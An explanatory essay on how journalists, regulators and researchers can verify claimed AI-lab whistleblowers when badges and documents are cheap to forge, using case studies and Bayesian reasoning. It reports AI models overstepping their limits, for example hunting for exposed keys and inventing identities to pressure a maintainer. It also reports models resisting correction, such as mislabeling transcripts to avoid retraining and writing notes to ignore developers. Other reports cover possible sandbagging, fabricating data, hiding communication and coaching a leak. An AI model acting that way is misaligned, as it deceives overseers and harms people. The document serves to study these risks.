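# How to verify AI lab whistleblowers when impersonation is cheap

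## What does a person claiming to be an AI lab insider have to prove?

An AI lab whistleblower is someone who works or used to work at a company that builds large AI models and who tells outsiders something the company has kept secret. Most go to a journalist, a government regulator or an independent safety researcher. Labs test their models for months before release and run versions that the public never sees, so sometimes only an insider can reveal a problem. The same secrecy makes the insider's story hard to check, and software can now forge a staff badge or a long internal report in minutes. Until someone has checked the story, the person is only a claimed insider, and the verifier, who must judge the claim, starts with little evidence.

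### Four questions that come apart

A verifier has to find out whether the person works where they say they do, whether they had access to what they describe, whether they are acting freely and honestly, and whether their claim is true. The first three questions concern the source's bona fides. Intelligence services have long graded the truth of the claim separately from the source.

Blake Lemoine's case shows why. In June 2022 Lemoine, a software engineer at Google, said publicly that LaMDA, an unreleased Google conversational system, had become sentient. His job was not in doubt, because Google confirmed in July that it had fired him. CNN (2022) reported that he had worked for seven years at Alphabet, Google's parent company. He also had access to LaMDA. *LaMDA Comes Alive?* recounts that Google's Responsible AI group was testing LaMDA chatbots for hate speech and other toxic output, and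 that Lemoine came away from that process with transcripts of nine conversations and a written argument that the model was a person. He also seems to have been sincere, since he hired a lawyer to defend LaMDA's right to exist, which was one of Google's reasons for putting him on leave.

Hardly anyone in the field believed Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient. *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’* (Kahn, 2022) said that if AI researchers could agree on one thing, it was that Lemoine was wrong. Google called the claim "wholly unfounded" and said LaMDA had been through 11 reviews, but it had an obvious interest in saying so, so the outside critics carry more weight. Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient* quotes Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had also fired and who had no reason to favour the company, explaining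 that such systems model how people express intent but do not develop any. The chatbot did produce the sentences Lemoine saw, but other researchers rejected his inference from them, and verifying his employment would not have resolved that disagreement.

People without inside access can also be right about a lab's models. In September 2026, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, two researchers outside OpenAI, reported that a swarm of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own, with tools) had taken over DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers. They had found it by searching the open internet. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, by Seetharaman and Satter, says the pair counted more than 15,000 edits in which agents shared ways to cheat on tasks and hide what they were doing. Server logs pointed to cloud machines that OpenAI sometimes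 uses. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged a day later that the agents were its own. About half the accounts on the wiki had names such as "OpenAIResearcher", and the researchers concluded that software was behind them.

That story did cite unnamed insiders. Two people told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had known of the episode for weeks, and four said that attempts to widen an internal inquiry had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation. The agents' activity is now beyond dispute, but what the lawyers did is still contested, so a verifier has to check the two claims separately even though they were reported together.

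Having access to a lab's internal material is also separate from being employed there. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in two researchers from the evaluator METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that they had a few days on site and that their scope was limited to about one week of events. These outsiders saw only some of OpenAI's internal material. A recruiter at OpenAI would pass any employment check but might not have seen any of it.

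A source may be acting under someone else's influence. The traditional worry is a rival company or a government, but an AI could also influence a source, though so far this has been described only in simulation. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, worked as an office assistant called Atlas in a fictional Anthropic team. Atlas found signs that a published safety result was badly overstated. The new model was supposed to withstand 150 examples in a known type of attack, but it had failed an earlier test at 15. Management told Atlas to drop the matter. Atlas tried to email outside auditors, found its email blocked, and turned to Jenny, a nervous junior researcher. It gave her a link to the files, kept her informed about how outsiders were relying on the bad figure, and drafted a question that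 she then posted in a channel shared with other labs.

Jenny would pass a check of her employment and access, and the concern was legitimate. But an AI had picked her evidence and supplied much of her motive. Aengus Lynch, the lead researcher, said in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) that it was hard to claim "the person who leaked had all the agency here". The same article quotes Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, objecting that one can build such scenarios to reach a chosen outcome and that Anthropic has an incentive to make its models look dangerous. The objection is fair when applied to how often such coaching happens, and Lynch and colleagues give no rate for it because they had no reliable way to score it automatically. The objection is weaker against the narrower point that a sincere employee may be passing on facts that somebody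 else selected.

### What insiders allege

Most of the claims at issue concern something an AI model does, or was trained or instructed to do, that its developer has not disclosed. They fall into six types, and each implies a different kind of access.

| Allegation | What it means | What the person would need to have seen |
|---|---|---|
| Secret instructions | The company gives the model undisclosed orders, for example in the hidden text that precedes each conversation | The instructions as deployed |
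| Trigger | Some input makes the model show a behaviour it otherwise does not show | The input, or the training data behind it |
| Hidden objective | The model pursues a goal that nobody has disclosed, whether training put it there on purpose or by accident | Training records or internal audits |
| Deliberate underperformance ("sandbagging") | The model does worse on tests than it could | Test logs, or better results from the same model |
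| Contaminated benchmark | Test questions leaked into the training data, so the score overstates ability | The training data |
| Internal incident | A model did something unauthorised and the company kept quiet | Logs, incident reports or staff messages |

An engineer on the billing team could honestly report an incident that the whole office was discussing, but would need to explain how they knew a secret trigger phrase. Unlike the other types, incidents are past events, and questioning the model may never show whether one took place.

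Lynch and colleagues measured something close to triggers and hidden objectives, the claims that sound most like fiction. They asked models to label transcripts in which another AI had refused an order, where the correct label was "non-compliant". The prompt included a sentence saying that transcripts with that label would be used to train the refusals away. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 attempts. When the sentence named "compliant" transcripts instead, the figure fell to 3.3%. Nobody had planted this behaviour. The researchers published their finding, whereas a whistleblower would be alleging that a company had found the same thing and not disclosed it.

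Claims about sandbagging are hard to verify because the company itself may not know whether they are true. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it wrote that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". The news site Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra was doing this on safety tasks it did not like. Williams spoke under his own name about his own area of work, so his employment and access need little checking, but it is still unclear whether Astra was sandbagging.

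### Strange behaviour on the public record

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published a procedure for disclosing misalignment, meaning cases where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* also includes six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour. The details of these reports are useful because any later story will be compared with them.

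*In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) and *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describe the same six incidents. In one, an unreleased model of the Astra family wrote instructions to itself in summaries of its own work, telling itself to ignore developers' messages and to "feel no obligation to be subservient". OpenAI found 27 such summaries. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote similar notes during training to conceal mistakes, and one read "Be transparent only if asked." In the third incident, a model was asked a routine question about earnings in a California county. It searched public code for exposed access keys, tried to use throwaway email accounts and, when it still had no figures, made them up. Another model, asked for a citation it did not have, uploaded a file to a public website so that it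 could cite it. In the last two incidents, agents communicated where they should not have. Some used an internal software store, Artifactory, as a message board, and others shared a workbook through public file hosts despite an instruction to use only local files.

A few years earlier, a stranger who described an AI leaving itself notes about not being subservient would have sounded like a crank. A verifier can no longer dismiss a claim just because it sounds that strange. The disclosure also gives a forger a story and the terms to tell it, including the name of the software store, Artifactory, so knowing that name is no proof of inside access.

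A story's absence from the public record is weak evidence against it. Forlini points out that the framework is voluntary, and OpenAI promised it only after outsiders had exposed the wiki episode. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers began finding more sites within hours of the first report on DseWiki. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, compiled mostly from what companies have published, warns that much more severe incidents may have gone unreported or uncaught.

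### Kinds of false source

An outside hoaxer has no connection with the company and wants amusement, attention or an embarrassed victim. The person who posed as a delivery-app insider in January 2026 was one. Hoaxers also fool people who ought to be on their guard. *OpenAI Fooled by Russian Pranksters* (Biddle, November 2026) reported that pranksters posing as a Ukrainian official got senior OpenAI national security staff to talk about their plans for military AI.

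A plant is a source whom someone else sends or controls to deceive the receiver. The plant's backer might want to damage a competitor, or to discredit a newsroom by feeding it a story that will turn out to be false. The tools for inventing a person are inexpensive and already used commercially for publicity. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots*, found an agency pitching its clients to journalists through invented publicists, some with AI-generated faces.

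A real employee who exaggerates or misunderstands is harder to deal with, because they pass every identity check. Lemoine is an example of one who misunderstood. Honest mistakes are unusually easy to make at AI labs, because the labs stage alarming events on purpose. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that many of the most worrying examples of AI misbehaviour come from controlled experiments and are easy to misread. The Atlas transcripts, for example, contain staff messages, named colleagues and an email from a simulated Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. An employee who came across one without its set-up could sincerely report that Claude had defied Amodei and arranged a leak.

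The newest kind is an AI agent that contacts people without anyone telling it to. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing agents on a hacking exercise, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how one agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and then, without being instructed to deceive, invented several online identities to press one of them to approve the code. The maintainer refused. Agents went beyond their task in only 10 of 122 runs, and AISI cautions that it cannot say how likely this is elsewhere. But a verifier could mistake a group of invented people vouching for one another for real corroboration.

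Agents also appear to have written to people unprompted. Tom's Guide reports that "Isabella Cognita", an agent running on Claude Opus 5, emailed the consciousness researcher Cameron Berg to offer its own perspective on his work. In one of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, emailed a journalist private notes and internal test data. The usual order of questions doesn't suit an agent like that, because it has no employment to verify, yet it had the access and may be right. The recipient also can't easily tell it from a plant. Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) relayed the case of an agent that had published an attack on a programmer who rejected its code, and a reader replied that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt. The reader seems right, and the recipient of an email almost never sees the prompt.

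### What each verifier decides

A journalist who publishes a false story accuses a company of something it did not do and makes the next true story easier to dismiss. Rejecting a true story can leave the public uninformed for as long as the company prefers. Even asking the company about the claim is risky, since it may warn the people under scrutiny. Reuters and the researchers refused to show OpenAI the wiki report before publication, and OpenAI replied that it could not respond meaningfully to something it had not read.

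A regulator that investigates a false tip wastes staff time and legal powers, but wrongly dismissing a tip may leave a dangerous practice running with the regulator's apparent approval. How much a tip adds depends on what companies must already report. Nolan writes that the EU's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days and the worst within two. An official in Brussels can therefore compare an insider's account with the company's own filing. The European Commission received a report on the wiki episode, though it would not say when. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not have covered these events, which means an American official may have no filing to compare with the tip.

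A safety researcher has to decide whether to test the model. Testing it on a false tip looks like the least serious mistake, since it wastes only some weeks and computing time, but it may also use up goodwill the researcher needs later. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Nolan that groups such as METR depend on the labs for access and want to stay on good terms with them. Ignoring a good tip leaves the reported behaviour in a model that people are using. A test that finds nothing can also mislead the researcher into clearing a model whose developer doubts its own ability to catch covert sandbagging.

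## What changed when fake insiders became cheap to produce?

The hoaxer behind the delivery-app hoax of January 2026 used a staff badge and a long technical report. The hoax did not involve an AI lab, but a fake lab employee would use the same kinds of evidence. One of the targets was Casey Newton, who runs the technology newsletter Platformer. His article *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* describes the exchange in detail, including the parts that fooled him.

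### The delivery-app hoax

On 2 January a new Reddit account called Trowaway_whistleblow posted a confession about an unnamed delivery app. The writer claimed to be a software engineer about to quit. The post said the company slowed down ordinary orders so that priority orders would look faster, gave drivers a "desperation score", and hid well-paid jobs from those who would accept anything. It gathered 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it on X drew more than 36 million views. Readers had some reason to believe it, because DoorDash had a history of taking drivers' tips and Uber had once run a secret system for evading law enforcement. Jones (2026), in *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction*, notes that some news outlets gave the allegations credibility before other journalists exposed them.

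Newton messaged the account, identified himself as a journalist and gave his contact on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The source replied nine minutes later and complained that other newsrooms had wanted more personal information than was safe to give. Newton said he still had to verify who he was talking to, and the source offered a photo of an Uber Eats employee badge with the name blurred. The badge looked plausible.

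Newton asked for more, and the next morning he received an 18-page paper titled "AllocNet-T: High-Dimensional Temporal Supply State Modeling". It carried the name of a "Marketplace Dynamics Group" at Uber, an October 2024 date and a "Confidential" watermark on every page. It had charts, diagrams and formulas, like the AI papers that Newton was used to reading and, he admits, perhaps half understanding. At first he believed it. Most of the paper described a system for computing the desperation score, but by the end it had also supported every other claim in the Reddit post, including those unrelated to the score. It had a section on evading regulators, which is odd for a paper on system design. The last pages proposed using Apple Watch data to find drivers in distress and listening through their phones for crying.

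The source then pressed Newton, saying that other reporters had the document too and asking when he would publish. Other reporters had indeed been contacted. Pixel Envy's *A Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an A.I. Scam* quotes a reporter at the newsletter Hard Reset who had received a fake internal document from the same person. Newton asked whether any current or former colleague could help him understand the paper, and the source answered, "Not really." Newton then uploaded the badge to Google's Gemini, which can look for a hidden watermark in images made with Google's tools. The check found that Google AI had generated or edited most or all of the image. When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the source wrote "Thats ok. Bye" and deleted the Signal account a few hours later.

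Newton also showed the paper to a former engineer at a ridesharing company, who found various mistakes in it. The engineer explained that companies run experiments and write them up in narrowly focused documents, and that they don't write down sinister plans. The first point is useful expert knowledge, but the second is weaker because companies do sometimes write down damaging things. A verifier who applied it strictly would reject some real leaks.

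The badge is much better evidence of a hoax than the source's behaviour. A frightened employee might also refuse to name colleagues or share a LinkedIn profile, particularly now that bots pose as journalists, and real sources also make spelling mistakes and disappear. According to TBPN Digest's (2026) summary of what Newton said afterwards, the hoaxer used Google's image tool, Nano Banana, to turn an NBC News reporter's genuine staff badge into an Uber Eats one. Starting from a real badge probably helped the fake look right, but Uber later confirmed that Uber Eats badges do not exist, according to The Verge's report as quoted in Slashdot's *Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an AI Scam*. Uber had an interest in discrediting the source, but thousands of its employees could have contradicted a false statement about its badges.

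Outsiders could test some of the story without knowing anything about the source. Restaurant Business reports that Harry Campbell, who founded a website for gig drivers, called the post's account of priority delivery verifiably false. TBPN Digest notes that the account was also inconsistent, because the writer called the priority fee worthless but then said the company delayed everyone else's orders, which would make the fee worth paying. Anyone can order a meal and time it, but claims about an unreleased AI model are seldom so easy to test.

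### What a watermark check can show

The watermark in the badge is called SynthID. When one of Google's tools makes an image, a neural network shifts the colour values of the pixels by amounts too small to see. A second network, trained with the first, can later detect the pattern. Google designed the pattern to survive ordinary changes such as cropping and compression. A positive result is therefore good evidence that Google's software handled the picture.

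A positive result does not quite prove forgery, because it covers images that Google's tools have edited as well as generated. An honest employee who used one of those tools to blur out a name could also get a positive result. Newton's result was damning mainly because Uber does not issue that kind of badge.

A verifier learns very little from a negative SynthID result. SynthID marks the output of Google's tools and any others that have adopted it, so a forger who uses a different generator or an ordinary photo editor leaves no mark. Heavy editing can also damage the mark. In all these cases the check gives the same result as it would for an honest photograph, so its likelihood ratio (how many times more probable the result is with a genuine source than with a false one) is barely above one. If the Uber hoaxer had used an image tool without SynthID, Newton would have found no mark when he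 uploaded the image, and he might have been reassured.

Asking a chatbot whether a picture looks fake is different from checking it for a watermark, and The Verge at first confused the two. Its reporter had received the same badge, and the first version of the story cited Gemini's comments on the picture, including comments about slightly misaligned words and the unlikely logo. The Verge's *That viral Reddit post about food delivery apps was an AI scam* (2026) now carries a correction explaining that the evidence was the watermark. The comment about the logo happened to be right, but Gemini's comments were based on how the picture looked, and Newton warns that AI systems are notoriously unreliable at identifying their own output.

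Text is even harder to check. The Verge also ran the original 586-word Reddit post through eight tools. Copyleaks, GPTZero, Pangram, Gemini and Claude rated it as probably AI-generated, ZeroGPT and QuillBot rated it as human, and ChatGPT gave no clear answer. The majority was probably right, but a reporter who used only QuillBot would have got the opposite answer. The tools may have improved since then. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Pangram now works with NewsGuard, a company that rates news outlets, and that Anthropic's Claude has begun watermarking the text it writes. It also quotes critics who consider Pangram inaccurate and accuse its users of witch hunts.

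Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would show only that software wrote a tip, and the tip could still be true. An engineer at an AI lab who fears that colleagues will recognise their style has good reason to let a model rewrite the message, as does someone writing in a second language. A verifier who discards every AI-written tip will therefore lose some of the most careful sources.

### Effort as evidence

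Explaining why the paper fooled him, Newton writes that for most of his career such a document would have seemed highly credible, largely because it would have taken so long to put together. Hardly anyone would spend weeks inventing a technical paper on market dynamics to trick one reporter, so a document's length and detail were evidence that it was real, even for a reader who could not follow the formulas. Software can now produce the report in minutes and the badge in seconds, so that inference no longer works.

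Forged leaks are much older than this technology. Newton recalls the documents about George W. Bush's time in the Texas Air National Guard that CBS aired in 2004, and the 2017 leak in which Russian military intelligence mixed phony emails from Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign with real ones. Intelligence services always had the resources to forge a long report, so the effort required never protected reporters much from them. It did protect reporters from people with less at stake, such as pranksters, who can now produce the same material.

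Checking material has not become easier at the same rate as faking it. Alexios Mantzarlis, who co-writes a newsletter about digital deception, told Newton that hoaxers can now slow reporters down with material convincing enough to need a proper review, at a scale that was impossible before. Such a hoax can waste reporters' time even if the story never runs. Mantzarlis assumed that the Uber hoax was a prank, but pointed out that Russian influence operations also use false leads to waste journalists' time.

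This hoaxer would still have found it hard to produce a colleague who would vouch for the document or a work history that others could confirm, because those require other people's cooperation or a record built up over years. Either would have been what economists call a costly signal, an act much harder for a false source than for a genuine one, as writing an 18-page paper used to be.

### Imitating a person

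The hoaxer's own typing helped raise suspicion. The Reddit post was fluent, but the Signal messages were short and full of mistakes, and Reddit readers noticed the same difference between the post and the replies below it. A hoaxer who let a model write the messages too would have avoided this problem.

Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues measured how well a model can pass for a particular person (*LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, 2026). They took 520 answers that well-known panellists had given on *Question Time*, a BBC political debate programme, in 2020 and 2021. For each answer, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo the same question and the opening paragraph of the speaker's Wikipedia article, and asked it to reply as that person in about 200 words. A representative sample of 948 British adults then rated answers on five-point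 scales, without being told beforehand that a model had written some of them.

The participants preferred the imitations. The table gives the size of this preference as a correlation, where 0 means no preference and 1 means that participants favoured the generated answer in every comparison.

| What participants saw | Authenticity | Relevance | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer and the speaker's name | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
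| The real and generated answers side by side | 0.28 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| One answer, the name and a short biography | 0.25 | not asked | not asked |

The result is more convincing because participants rated a real answer as clearly less authentic when the researchers attached it to the wrong speaker. They were using what they knew about the speakers, and the model matched those expectations better than the speakers did. Participants also judged about half of the generated answers to differ in content from the real ones, so the model was not simply reproducing what the speakers had said. The researchers examined 50 of the pairs judged different and found that in 13 the model had taken a different position from the real speaker.

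The panellists spoke live on national television, which helps explain why the model's prepared text seemed more coherent. The participants were also members of the public who had no reason to suspect a trick, while a verifier should start out suspicious and can ask follow-up questions. On the other hand, Herbold and colleagues collected the ratings in June 2024 with a model that is now several generations old, and it worked from a single paragraph about each speaker. The model hardly ever used phrases such as "I think", which the real speakers used often, but this did not hurt its ratings. A forger could add such phrases with a one-line instruction. Inventing a lab employee is also easier in one respect than imitating a politician, because the verifier has usually never heard the supposed employee speak.

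### More tips than anyone can check

Daniel Stenberg leads the small team that maintains curl, a free data-transfer program that Apple and Microsoft ship with their operating systems. Until early 2026 the project ran a bug bounty, which paid outsiders who reported security flaws. Like whistleblowers' tips, these reports come from strangers who claim to know of a hidden defect, and somebody has to work out whether it is real.

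During 2025 the team began to receive many worthless AI-generated reports. LWN, a news site for open-source developers, lists what Stenberg tried. He added a form requiring reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned people, but they could open a new account the next day. Shaming them publicly worked to some degree. The project gave up and closed the bounty on 1 February.

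More important for anyone designing a tip line, Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* in April that the junk was no longer a problem, although reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate. Almost all still involved AI, but most were now very good. The team was confirming 15 to 16% as real vulnerabilities, which matched or exceeded the rate before AI, and a growing share of the rest pointed to lesser bugs.

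Ending the payments may have driven off the people who were only after money. But the tools were improving at the same time, and maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend. The poll was informal, by his own account, but it suggests that better tools explain much of the change. If so, a rule against AI-written reports would have looked sensible in 2025 but would have rejected nearly all the good ones a few months later.

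The team's workload did not fall as the reports improved. In a May post quoted by Willison (2026), Stenberg said that more than one report was arriving each day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and that his wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time. At one report a day, with 15 or 16% confirmed, the team would have to read about 25 other long, detailed reports a month to find about five vulnerabilities. Each of those reports deserved a proper look, which takes longer than rejecting a careless fake.

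The team then stopped taking vulnerability reports for the whole of July. Stenberg (2026) called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He knew of no harm from the pause but conceded that it was too early to be sure. He ignored one report sent to his private address during the pause. In the autumn, a report revealed a flaw that led the team to bring its next release forward by a few weeks. It was only the third flaw since 2021 that they had rated as high severity. If that report had arrived in July, the team would not have read it. A regulator such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which receives tens of thousands of tips a year, could hardly stop taking them for a month.

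Unlike most verifiers, curl's maintainers can also run the program's code to see whether a reported flaw is there. Someone who receives an account of a concealed incident at an AI lab may have no such test, so each plausible false tip could take longer to rule out.

### False tips that nobody ordered

In all these cases a person decided to send something, but Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, includes a case in which no person made that decision. One of the four kinds of behaviour it describes is Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request, but the Philadelphia police then identified themselves as one of them.

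*After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (Fortune, 2026) reports that on 18 July Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a police site that collects information about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the tip form. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) quotes the message: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." The model left no name or contact details.

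The tip did not damage the investigation. The site's records showed it marked as spam, and it never reached the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them almost twelve weeks later. It is mildly reassuring that the filter caught it, but the filter might also catch a real tip, because a nervous witness might send one vague sentence without a name. There is no public explanation of why this message counted as spam. Anthropic described the real-world impact of the cases it had found as minimal, and Stan reports that Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal tests.

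During AISI's tests in July, an agent used false profiles to pressure a software maintainer, which came closer to deliberate deception. AISI has found no resulting harm and traces 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions it counted to one model, Mythos 5. AISI cannot yet be certain when the agent understood that it was dealing with the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test.

Both cases weaken Newton's approach of asking who would go to so much trouble and why. In Philadelphia nobody went to any trouble, and nobody had a grudge or hoped to be paid. In AISI's case the agent was trying to finish its exercise, but the maintainer who refused its code could not have guessed that from the messages. AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than on any technical barrier.

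## How much should each piece of evidence count?

Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives verifiers a better way to weigh evidence than counting items, which would rate a forger with three files above an honest employee with one. It also explains why a badge and a report, which would once have been enough to verify a whistleblower, are now weak evidence.

### Bayes' rule and a worked example

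The rule is easiest to use with odds. If one claimed insider in 50 is genuine, there is one genuine source for every 49 false ones, so the odds are 1 to 49. New evidence changes the odds by multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the source is genuine before the verifier looks at the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting that evidence from a genuine source, divided by the probability of getting it from a false one. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 counts against the source. The probability that the source is genuine equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

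*Using Bayesian networks to guide the assessment of new evidence*, which applies the rule to a criminal appeal, states that the two hypotheses must exclude each other and leave no third possibility. "Honest and right" and "hoaxer" would fail that test, because an honest employee may be mistaken. The example below therefore uses "genuine" to mean only that the person works where they say they do, which would include Blake Lemoine. The figures are illustrative.

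| Evidence | Combined ratio | Posterior odds | Probability that the source is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| Badge photo and long document, when each had a ratio of 20 | 400 | 400 to 49 | 89% |
| The same two items with ratios of 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 to 49 | 4% |
| The same two items, plus control of a work email account at a ratio of 50 | 112.5 | 112.5 to 49 | 70% |

Most of the increase in the last row comes from the email account, which on its own would bring the probability to about 51%. Weak evidence shifts a probability most when it is already near 50%, so the badge and document then add another 19 points, although they added only two when the verifier had nothing else.

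Nobody has measured the likelihood ratio for a lab's staff badge, but there are figures for identity cards. Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra (2026), in *From Forgeries to Foundation Models*, describe an underground seller that charged about $15 for a convincing fake passport or licence. They also made 140 fake cards with generative editing tools, printed them on plastic and photographed each with four devices. They then tested nine systems, a mix of detectors and general AI models, on these 560 images and 136 images of genuine cards. OpenAI's GPT-5 accepted 94% of the genuine images and 37% of the fakes, a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. The highest ratio among the nine was about 3.4, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

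A rejection was more informative. GPT-5 rejected 63% of the fakes and 6% of the genuine images, so a rejection was nearly 11 times as likely with a fake. These models are no longer the newest, and four photographs of one card are not independent tests. Still, a ratio of 1.5 for a badge photo doesn't seem too low.

A specialist document examiner might do better. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, 2026) found that publicly available image generators copied the look of identity documents but failed to reproduce their structural and forensic details. That is a fair reason to give document examination some weight. Examination helps less with a blurred photo of a staff badge, because the examiner may have no genuine badge to compare it with.

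### When two items come from one forger

The 89% in the table has a second problem, even if both ratios really are 20. Multiplying the ratios assumes that a false source with a badge is no more likely than any other false source to have a document, but in the delivery-app hoax one person produced both.

Suppose that 60% of genuine sources would send a badge photo and, independently, 60% would send a document, while 3% of false sources would send each. Each item then has a likelihood ratio of 20. If false sources also sent the two items independently, the pair would have a ratio of 400, which would raise a 2% probability that the source is genuine to 89%. But if half of the false sources who forge a badge also forge a document, the document's ratio once the verifier has the badge is 60% divided by 50%, or 1.2. The pair then has a ratio of 24, and the probability rises only to 33%, even though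 each item on its own still has a ratio of 20.

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates how quickly agreement between reports loses value as their errors become correlated. In its model, three reports agree and each is right 65% of the time. If their errors are independent, they count as three reports. They count as only 1.7 independent reports if the correlation is 0.3, 1.27 if it is 0.6, and one if it is 1. The combined likelihood ratio falls from 6.4 with independent errors to 1.9 with perfectly correlated errors.

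If the errors in k reports follow a bell curve and have correlation ρ with one another, the reports count as much as k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. Verbatim copies have a correlation of 1, so they add nothing to the original. With a correlation of 0.5, ten reports count as much as 1.8 independent ones, and no number of reports can count as more than 2.

People are bad at discounting repeated information. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) reports experiments in which many participants treated related signals as separate evidence, so their beliefs shifted too far when information was repeated. A reporter who sees the same allegation on Reddit, in two newsletters and in a private message may have only one source.

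Counting each origin only once can discard too much. Three engineers who attended the same meeting share an origin, but each remembers it separately, so throwing out two of their accounts loses information. Shao and colleagues told AI models to follow a rule of this kind. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it in all 744 cases where the reports erred independently, and their estimates ended up further from the correct answer.

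Two items together sometimes deserve more weight than their separate ratios indicate. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) gives the example of two independent witnesses who tell the same unusual story. Either might be lying, but two liars would be unlikely to invent the same odd details. Similarly, if two strangers separately named the same unpublished trigger phrase, a verifier could give the match great weight. The argument fails if the phrase has appeared online or the two have been in touch, so the verifier has to find out where each of them learned the phrase.

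Control of a work email account looks independent of the badge and document, because an image generator can't provide it. But someone who broke into an employee's account could send the email and attach real documents from the inbox, and then the email and documents wouldn't be independent because both came from the same theft.

### Why some acts are hard to fake

Economists have a model of why effort used to work as evidence. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) models how an employer can recognise able workers before hiring them. In its example, one group of workers is worth 1 each to the employer and another is worth 2 each. Both groups can buy education, which doesn't change their worth. A quantity y of education costs a less able worker y and a more able worker y/2, because the more able worker finds it easier. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a set amount of education, y*,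 and 1 to everyone else.

A worker who doesn't get the education ends up with 1. A less able worker who gets it ends up with 2 − y*, and so is better off without it if the requirement, y*, is more than 1. A more able worker who gets it ends up with 2 − y*/2, and so is better off with it if y* is less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups. At 1.5, for instance, a less able worker who got the education would end up with 0.5, and a more able one with 1.25.

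The signal separates the two groups only if it costs one group more than the other. Suppose software lets everyone produce it at the same low cost, c per unit. Then the less able stay out only if c × y* is more than 1, and the more able take part only if c × y* is less than 1. No required amount y* can meet both conditions. A verifier who responds to forgeries that are easy to make by demanding 50 pages instead of 18 has this problem.

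Leaked documents may be worse than useless as evidence that a source is genuine. A real employee who copies one risks dismissal, while a forger risks almost nothing, so a strict demand for documents could drive away honest sources and leave the hoaxers.

Data from Freelancer.com, a site where programmers and others bid for short jobs, fit the model well. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found that before AI writing tools spread, tailoring a proposal one standard deviation better improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less. Tailoring took effort, and it predicted whether the worker would finish the job. After the tools spread, employers gave tailoring much less weight, and it no longer predicted success. In a simulated market with no written signal, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

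*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the effect of the same site introducing its own AI letter-writing tool in April 2023. The correlation between tailoring and getting an employer's reply fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell them apart from those written with it. Employers turned to work histories instead, and the correlation between replies and a worker's reputation score rose by 22%. The paper found no change in the overall amount of hiring.

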